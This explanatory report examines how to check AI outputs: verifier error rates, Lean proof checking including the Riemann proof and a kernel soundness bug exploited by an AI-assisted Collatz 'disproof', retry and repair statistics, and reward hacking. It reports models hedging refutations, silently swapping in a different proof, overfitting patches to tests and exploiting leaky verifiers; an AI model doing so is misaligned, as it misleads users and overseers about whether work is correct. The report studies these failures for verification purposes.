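| Ordinary instructions | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Try the opposite | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Find two rules | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

These are simple averages of the published results. In their summary, Jhaveri and colleagues report an improvement from 42% to 56%, which is the average of the two remedies for the versions with reasoning. The other versions improved a little with one remedy and did worse with the other. Extra computation may explain some of the improvement, because most of the reasoning versions wrote more under the new instructions. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B wrote about the same amount when it looked for two rules but found 58% of the rules instead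 of 34%.

Testing examples that fit a guess can sometimes refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 refutes the guess because the sequence fits the guess but not the real rule. Later psychologists made this objection to Wason's study. Jhaveri and colleagues accept it but note that the hidden rules in their own study are generally broad. The same model might look less biased on a task with narrower rules. Someone who asks a model to test a rule should therefore request both examples that fit the rule and examples that don't.

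The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on the triples proposed under the "try the opposite" instruction. The trained models did better than the untrained ones even without the instruction, and the benefit extended to a different discovery task. When allowed to retry up to five times, the smaller trained model solved 60% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 33% for its untrained version. However, the models were told between attempts that their previous answer was wrong, and a user who is still checking an answer can't tell the model that. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the bias of current models may differ.

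### A strict verifier rejects true claims

A verifier model can give a verdict without running anything, and it can err in either direction. The models in Jin and colleagues' study of medical images were too lenient. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (Catalán Gris and Gerdes, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 tended to be too strict.

Researchers paired each of 235 claims from articles in a linguistics journal with a false counterpart. For example, one true claim was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with one type of subject, and its false counterpart was that they combine with another. Judging from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the false claims but also 48% of the true ones. Adding an explicit "not" to make the false claims easier to spot didn't help, as GPT-5.2 then rejected 89% of them.

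If 70% of the claims a user wants to check are true, about 94% of those GPT-5.2 accepts will be true, so its acceptance is useful. But about 55% of the claims it rejects will also be true, so a user who deletes every rejected claim will delete more true claims than false ones. The user would do better to have a person check the rejected claims or to look for a source.

The format of the request changed both error rates. When GPT-5.2 judged ten claims at a time instead of one, it accepted more of the true claims (69%, up from 52%) but also more of the false ones (19%, up from 8%). A company that measures a verifier's error rates on single claims and then submits claims in batches to save money will therefore get different error rates. In a different task, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose the more accurate of two claims. It chose the true claim over its false counterpart in 73% to 81% of cases,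 but it also picked a winner when both claims were true or both were false.

Some of the false claims it accepted were vague. It described one, about how "related" certain expressions in three languages appear, as too vague to falsify easily. That was sensible, but it should then have abstained instead of accepting the claim. In another case, it invented a theoretical reason why a false claim might be true.

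Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the high rejection rate more to caution than to ignorance. This is plausible, because changing only the format of the request could make the model accept many more true claims. But their study covers one model and one journal, and it treats every published claim as true. Linguists disagree about theory, so an expert might also dispute some of the 48%.

### Rejecting an output when any reviewer finds a fault

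Running several reviews and rejecting the output if any of them finds a fault can catch more errors. If one review catches a share *d* of wrong outputs and wrongly faults a share *a* of correct ones, *k* independent reviews catch 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k* of the wrong outputs and reject 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* of the correct ones. At GPT-5.2's rates, two independent reviews would reject over 99% of false claims and 73% of true ones. The second review would hardly reduce false acceptances, because the first would miss few false claims.

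A more selective reviewer has more to gain. The table assumes that each review catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly faults 5% of correct ones. The third column assumes that one wrong output in five contains an error that no copy of the reviewer can detect, and that each review catches 75% of the other wrong outputs.

| Reviews | Wrong outputs caught, if misses are independent | Wrong outputs caught, if reviewers share a blind spot | Correct outputs rejected |
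|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 23% |

With a shared blind spot, going from two reviews to five catches only five more wrong outputs in every hundred and rejects 13 more correct ones. The real figures depend on the reviewers, and if their false alarms also overlap, the last column would rise more slowly. The measured overlap in models' errors makes the independent column too optimistic for most panels. Using a different model can help, as Song found.

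The rule works much better when a reviewer has to support its objection with evidence that a person or program can check. A reviewer of code can supply an input on which the program fails, and a reviewer of a report can quote the source sentence that contradicts the report. If the input is invalid or the sentence isn't there, the objection fails and the output stands. When a model tested on REFUTE found a failing input, running the program showed that the model was right. Requiring evidence removes many false alarms with little extra work for the user. It doesn't catch errors that every reviewer misses, and an objection without evidence may still be correct, so it makes sense to escalate unsupported objections when the stakes are high.

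### When the refutation is there but nobody notices

A model may recognise that a claim is false and still fail to make that clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from multiple-choice exam questions in five languages. In some requests, the user only asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for search terms or academic papers on the topic.

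Most models objected less often when the statement was part of a request for something else, and their objections were less direct. Across the seven models, 65.3% of responses to such requests contained an objection. The models mixed objection with praise or agreement in 29.4% of responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1%. These responses averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. Models were also less likely to object to a statement the user attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

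The researchers then had 300 people, who spoke English, German or Chinese, rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only responses that explicitly rejected the statement reliably lowered the ratings. Even after these responses, English speakers called the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect objections, both figures were about 29%. Among Chinese speakers, the only responses that significantly changed the ratings were those that agreed first and then objected indirectly. The participants were paid survey-takers who didn't know they were supposed to look for errors, so someone deliberately checking a claim would probably notice more.

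An automated check that searches a review for the words "this is false" would miss an objection phrased as "an oversimplification", and a hurried reader might too. Asking only whether the claim is true, and requiring the verdict before the explanation, would avoid much of the problem. The researchers also tried starting the model's answer with "Wait a minute". This made models object to more false statements, and in English some models objected as often as when asked directly. It also made them object to some true statements, so anyone who uses such a prompt should measure its effect on true claims too.

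## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

A machine-checked proof leaves at least two things for people to check: whether the formal statement means what they intended, and whether the checking program works. They also need to check any accompanying explanation in ordinary language, because the computer has checked only the formal version.

A proof checker is far more reliable than a verifier model at checking the steps of a formal proof. The programming-languages group of the ACM, a computing society, has called Lean "the de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics, according to slides from Lean (2026). A proof in Lean must spell out the statement and every step in code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against fixed logical rules. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, that only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A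 person, a search program or an LLM can produce the proof, because the kernel checks the finished version.

However, Lean also accepts code that proves nothing:

```lean
theorem a : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
def b : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
theorem c : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

All three lines compile, meaning Lean processes them without an error, but only `a` contains a proof. Its statement follows the colon, and the proof, `rfl`, is at the end. The line for `b` names a false statement without a proof. In `c`, the word `sorry` replaces a missing proof, and Lean gives only a warning.

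A user can expose `c` by asking Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, meaning everything it assumes without proof. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who think they have proved something, allows only three standard axioms. If the list contains any others, the proof is incomplete or rests on an extra assumption.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

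A theorem called `TheRiemannHypothesis` can state anything. The Lean community warns that people can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Logan (2025) offered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on a Lean discussion forum in April, saying that the code compiled and contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. David Loeffler, a number theorist, replied that it was not a valid proof of the hypothesis "or indeed of anything remotely like it".

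The same problem affects proofs about software. Someone could write a valid formal proof that the sorting function that drops repeats always returns its list in ascending order, but the proof would not help a user who wanted to keep the repeats.

AI systems can make this kind of mistake in large numbers. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a project from spring 2026 in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta's paper reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader, Brian Nugent, found that in algebraic geometry the project had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Meta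 had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

### Four criteria and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 12 November 2026 the Xena Project, a blog associated with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, published four criteria for a claim that Lean has checked a proof. Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Alpöge (2026) wrote in his announcement that the formal version was finished but that he had yet to write the argument up properly.

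The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part one half.

People could therefore judge the proof by criteria that were already public when it appeared. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four.

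| Criterion | What would have failed it | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | It says something other than the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Lean reports an error in any of the 175,187 files | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves that statement | The theorem in the code differs from Mathlib's statement | Two independent tools found that they match |
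| The proof is valid | A proof checker rejects a step | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Only the top row depends on human judgement about meaning, and it was the easiest to prepare in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. The statement is only a couple of lines of code, so a mathematician can check it by eye. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one. The exception for 1 ensures that this value can't affect the hypothesis.

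To test the third criterion, members of the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. The tools compared this file with Alpöge's theorem, so a redefined zeta function or a misleading name in his 17 million lines would not have been enough to pass.

### What the checkers did

A Lean file can run code while Lean compiles it, so a file written to deceive might interfere with its own check. The communities avoided this by exporting the proof to an inert data file and checking that file instead. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the exported file's size as 62 gigabytes.

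Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his checks within a day. The five main theorems, including the hypothesis and a more general version for a family of related functions, depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

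A few runs did not produce a verdict at first. The checker lean4lean stopped at its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the file because they did not support one of its constructions. Sutherland correctly recorded this as "not a rejection", because a checker that can't process a proof gives no evidence about whether the proof is valid. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have had to misreport this outcome.

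The Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Someone else's run may have finished earlier. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted all the files one at a time, and other checkers had accepted the export.

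The proof checkers con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. This covers possible faults in Lean's logic as well as in its code. People still have to rely on the computers and on the software that turned the checkers' source code into working programs.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company whose model helped write the proof. Claude ran other programs that gave the verdict, which would be worrying if it had come from Claude itself. Both men also published their results in a form that others can check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to his scripts and a dated log. Sutherland's page lists digital fingerprints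 of the files, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can confirm that they have the same proof and check it again.

### A certified theorem that few people understand

The communities certified the classical hypothesis and its proof, but not any written account, and no complete one existed on 21 November. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, but the 22 November version relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The guide could still be wrong even though the theorem has been checked, but a gap in it would not undermine the theorem.

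According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof on 25 November: one of about 300,000 lines, meant to be more readable, and one of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors. The original proof's length was therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem needs. Alpöge later said he was joking when he mentioned a written proof of more than 250,000 pages.

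On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the note draws on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein and explains the central mechanism without the computational detail. Lean has not checked the note either, so mathematicians will need to read it themselves, and it is short enough for them to do so.

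The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI system had produced the proof. Buzzard had been blunter in September, when Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. He compiled it himself and said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

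How much it matters that people don't yet understand a machine-checked proof depends on what they want from it. Such a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would let number theorists drop the "if" from results that begin "If the Riemann Hypothesis is true", but those hoping for methods to use on other problems would have to wait until people understood it.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The fourth criterion requires several checkers because a single one can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who works on verified proof checkers, published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody knows whether this holds for every starting number.

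Because of a flaw, Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and soon released a corrected version. This account comes from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

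The Collatz result alone did not prove that Lean was at fault, because the conjecture might be false. The reduction to a contradiction mattered because everyone knows in advance that no correct checker can accept one. Gopinathan had therefore found an oracle for the checker, although nobody has one for the conjecture.

A contradiction also casts doubt on every other verdict from the same checker. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 7 is even and another that 7 is not even. If 7 is even, then "7 is even or the Collatz conjecture is false" must be true. But 7 is not even, so the conjecture must be false. The same two steps would prove that the conjecture is true, or anything else. Such a checker is *unsound*, meaning it can accept a proof of a false statement. Proofs that don't use the flaw remain valid, and people can confirm this by running them through the corrected checker.

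### Why two checkers were not enough

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, because the week-old version he used had a bug unrelated to Lean's flaw. The proof exploited Lean's flaw in a way that this bug also let through. Nanoda's developer had since fixed the bug after someone else reported it. Lean4lean had the same flaw as Lean's kernel, because the relevant part of its code was copied from the kernel and adapted.

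Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Accidental mistakes will therefore rarely get past two independent checkers. But a person or an AI system can deliberately search for a proof that both checkers will accept. If each checker has a flaw, a single proof may be able to exploit both, even if the flaws are different.

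Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. That is plausible, since Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in Lean's kernel a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The bug in the Collatz case, unlike the one Hulin found, affected the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs.

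Lean (2026) advises updating the external checker as well as Lean itself. Alpöge's library used a later version of Lean than the one with the fix. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

People who looked at the Collatz code could see that it cheated. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a wager, predicts that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny, but the other party to the bet disagrees. Human scrutiny is a much weaker safeguard for a proof of 17 million lines, so such a proof depends more on independent checkers. Some of these checkers have been proved sound, which also helps.

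### A wrong written proof and a correct Lean proof

When a proof exists in ordinary language as well as in Lean, people may assume that the Lean version confirms the written one. Bastounis and colleagues show why it may not. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, to translate a short argument about this polynomial:

**p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1**

The theorem is that *p(x)* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof relies on factorising the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. The theorem is true, but both steps are wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the factorisation equals −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

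The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 when *x* is at least −1, so the theorem follows. The user had asked GPT-6 Astra to write the original argument in Lean, but it found the correct factorisation and wrote a Lean proof that used it instead. That proof compiled, so a user who checked only whether the code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was right.

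An AI system that translates a proof into Lean usually tries one version after another until Lean accepts it. If the original argument contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, so the system has to repair the error or find another proof. Lean's acceptance is therefore very strong evidence for the theorem, but only weak evidence that the written argument is correct.

A correct formal proof rules out a false conclusion, which is a common reason for a written proof to be wrong, but the written proof may still reach its true conclusion through a faulty step. Bastounis and colleagues go further and hold that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one, which seems slightly too strong.

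### Four derivatives on paper and five in Lean

The case that prompted their paper is much harder. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the proof, a smooth flow can *blow up*, or stop being smooth after a finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that the proof came as a written paper with a formal version in Lean.

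Lemma 8.6 of the written paper takes a smooth function *F* on a torus, which is like a square whose opposite edges are joined, and finds another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*. It bounds the size of that function and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

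The difference comes from how the two proofs add up the frequencies that make up *F*. Each frequency *k* is a pair of whole numbers, and |*k*| is its distance from zero. Solving the equation can magnify the part of *F* at frequency *k* by about 1 + |*k*|. Four extra derivatives shrink it by the fourth power of 1 + |*k*|, which leaves:

**(1 + |k|) / (1 + |k|)⁴ = 1 / (1 + |k|)³**

The number of frequencies at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*. The total therefore behaves like the sum of *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power instead of a third, which requires one more derivative.

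This is a mismatch, not a contradiction, because both bounds can be true. The written argument for four derivatives looks sound, and the functions in the lemma are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order. But Lean has checked only the weaker bound. A mathematician using Lemma 8.6 for a function with exactly *m* + 4 derivatives would have to check the written proof herself.

Bastounis and colleagues give a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The Lean version uses a different argument to reach a different formula, which includes an additional quantity. The two bounds are hard to compare, so it isn't clear that one is weaker than the other.

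The paper accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and it does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. It concludes that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. It includes no reply from OpenAI.

They partly automated the comparison by telling GPT-6 Astra which lemma concerned them and asking it to point out any differences between the paper and the code. Its answer took about three and a half minutes and included the relevant lines of each. Checking that answer by hand was slow and delicate, but someone comparing a long paper with its formal version could use a model in the same way to decide where to look. A lemma would fail the test if nobody could find a Lean theorem with the same assumptions and conclusion, and failure would mean only that the lemma still needs a human check.

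### The limits of automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their argument starts with a polynomial equation in at least ten variables, *n*, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

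That identity is true of any number, but *r* may not exist. A simpler equation, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0, illustrates this. It has a solution for every *n*, because *x*₁ can equal *n* and *x*₂ can equal zero. There is therefore no smallest *n* without a solution, so *r* does not exist.

Lean can accept a translation anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns zero when the set is empty. The code then takes *n* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and Lean proves the identity for a number that the textbook never defined. Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies one, as it does for the zeta function at 1. Here, though, no exception stops that value from affecting the result.

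A faithful translator would have to detect that *r* doesn't exist and refuse to translate the passage. The theorem is that no program can always tell whether *r* exists, even if it could solve the *halting problem*. That problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. More complicated definitions of *n* make the translator's task harder without limit. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning harder than any problem at a finite level in a standard ranking of difficulty.

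The result depends on the strong assumptions that the translator handles every such equation, always gives an answer, and refuses whenever the number doesn't exist. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may abstain, because it can leave the hard cases to someone else. A translator could also state the hidden assumption and prove the identity "if such an *n* exists", which seems a reasonable translation of what the textbook meant. Human mathematicians have no general method for deciding these cases either.

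The theorem supports a narrower point, that retrying until the code compiles cannot guarantee a faithful translation, because compiling does not test whether the translation is faithful. It does not explain the mistranslations in the Navier–Stokes code, where the AI system had a definite lemma to translate and Lean accepted a different one.

### One famous theorem and 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof was unusually easy to certify for its size because it had one famous statement, which experts had put into Mathlib and vetted long before anyone needed it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised fourteen.

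Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because it includes only problems that someone found and reported. A revision may also have fixed only the wording. Even when a manuscript has a valid Lean proof, its main theorem may not be in Mathlib. In that case, the Lean community considers verification incomplete until a Lean expert confirms that the formal statement matches the claim. Experts had to do this once for the Riemann Hypothesis, but they have to do it for every theorem in a collection of new results. A computer can check 17 million lines in minutes, but that does not speed up the experts' work.

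## Does a passed test still count after many attempts?

A pass after many attempts is usually weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, and it can be much weaker if the system used the test results to improve its output. Many AI systems now produce an output, test it and try again until something passes, and the user may see only the output that passed.

Suppose an LLM is writing a program for a hard task, and each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct. Correct programs always pass the tests, and so do 5% of wrong ones. In the formula for the value of a pass, *p* is 0.01, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0.05. An attempt passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%. Of the programs that pass, 17% are correct (0.01/0.0595). The table shows the possible results if the system stops at the first pass.

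| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | The user gets a correct program | The user gets a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 7.7% | 38.1% |
| 50 | 4.7% | 16.0% | 79.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 16.8% | 83.0% |

The share of accepted programs that are correct is 17%, however many attempts the system makes. With one attempt, the user usually gets no program, which is reasonable for a task the model can hardly do. If the system makes 100 attempts, she almost always gets one, but it is usually wrong.

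Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *s* is the probability that one attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a correct output within *N* attempts is:

**(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

The first part is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and the second is the chance that anything passes. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same.

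The same *p* can't be used for every task. In Iyengar's example, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 128 mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Why later passes are worth less

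Now suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are as hard as the one above. With the same tests, the value of a pass then depends on which attempt produced it.

| Attempt that passed | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|
| 1st | 94% |
| 2nd | 67% |
| 3rd | 28% |
| 10th | 17% |

Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after two attempts, so later passes come almost entirely from hard tasks, where most passing programs are wrong.

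In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and accepted the first program that passed the original tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

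The researchers also calculated the best limit on attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing costs nothing. If the harm is great enough, the best limit is zero. The limit varied between models because for some, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts.

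Retrying can't always make a weak model as good as a strong one. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, no number of retries will let it match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

Iyengar confirms that success has a ceiling when tests accept some wrong outputs on every task. When *f* is close to zero on some tasks, success can keep rising slowly with more attempts. On HumanEval's original tests, *f* also depended on the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' accepted programs were less often wrong. These findings can both be true, because a strong model writes few wrong programs, but the ones it does write are more likely to pass. A user who switches to a better model therefore has to measure *f* again.

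Asking an AI judge more often doesn't reliably lower *f*. Using verdicts from eight judges, Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine verdicts. On mathematics answers, the majority accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for the single verdict, because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. On difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single verdict.

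### Choosing among finished candidates

A system could try to refute all the candidate programs and keep the one that holds up best, instead of accepting the first that passes. İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, tested 26 methods of this general kind, including searching for counterexamples, checking metamorphic relations, repairing programs and choosing the candidate that behaves most like the others. Small models wrote eight programs for each task, and each method had to do better than returning the first program that passed the visible tests, with the same amount of generation. Programs counted as correct if they passed a separate set of hidden tests.

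None of the 26 methods was reliably better than the simple rule. In the closest, the model tried to refute and revise its own program. This solved 60 of 80 tasks, compared with 55 for the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another method deleted candidates classified as refuted, including 47 of the 170 correct programs that had passed the visible tests.

İşcan gives three reasons for the failures. First, hard tasks often had no correct program to choose, and for 16 of 30 such tasks, 16 attempts produced none. Second, the available clues hardly distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones among those that had passed the visible tests. Third, it was very rare for most passing programs to be wrong while a correct one was also available.

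A perfect chooser would still have gained between 6 and 17 tasks in five of the six combinations of model and outside benchmark. Choosing by majority behaviour gained at most three. So a better program was sometimes available, but these methods couldn't identify it. The study has a single author and tested only models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Stronger models may be better at refuting their own candidates.

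The largest gain came from recovering correct programs that had failed only because of how the model presented them, for example under the wrong function name. This change had nothing to do with refutation, and it raised one model's score from 29 to 41 of 164 tasks.

### Repairing an output until it passes

When a system chooses among finished candidates, none of them has been adapted to the test, so *f* is the same for each one. But in repair, the model changes a program in response to a failed test. The change may correct the mistake or only make the program pass, so repair can raise *f*. If *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, a pass multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 2 instead of 20.

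Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied 449 programming tasks. One system wrote a patch for each task and another wrote a test, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At first, 229 patches passed their test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. The researchers then had the model repair the other 220 for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests.

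The rise from 22% to 64% doesn't show how much repair increased *f*. The tasks left for repair were those on which the first patch had failed, so they were probably harder, and a new attempt without feedback might also have produced many wrong passes. The model could also change the test, although it usually changed only the patch. Even so, the patches that passed after repair were much less reliable than those that passed at first. Eight repaired patches were correct, but one of them had been correct before repair, and repair broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five tasks.

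Hiding the test from the model didn't solve the problem. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, 8 of the 14 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 11 of 16 failed.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on larger projects. They gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check grouping and joining separately, while a hidden test checked a query that did both. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Gaps were generally larger on bigger programs, and giving agents more steps didn't reliably close them.

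Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, or exploiting a test instead of doing the task it is meant to check. That seems too broad, because an agent could try to build a working database without exploiting the tests and still fail to make its features work together. Either way, the visible tests are misleading for someone relying on the program.

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found this kind of overfitting less troublesome than people had assumed, and uses passing the tests as its main measure of success. Whether that measure is reasonable depends on the tests, and many wrong patches have passed the ones used for SWE-bench.

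### Training a model against the test

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever its outputs pass a test. Training changes the model itself, so it can affect every later output, whereas repair changes only one. Even if *f* was measured accurately before training, the test may pass a much larger share of the trained model's faulty outputs.

The kind of error matters more than the starting rate, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this sort of training. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the model can learn to trigger an error, its progress may stall or its performance may collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) explains that random mistakes average out over many attempts, while a test that always accepts a particular wrong program rewards the model every time it writes that program.

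*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted wrong numbers if they were close enough to the right answer. Training a model against it drove the rate of false acceptances close to 100%. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing only numbers on one side of the right one, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. The model probably learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

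Evidence from random errors is more encouraging. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected 5% of programs, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. But the best score was 0.781 even when both rates were 50%, which makes the verifier no better than a coin toss, so much of the score must have come from something other than the verdicts, probably what the model could already do. The experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

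### Deciding beforehand what counts as a pass

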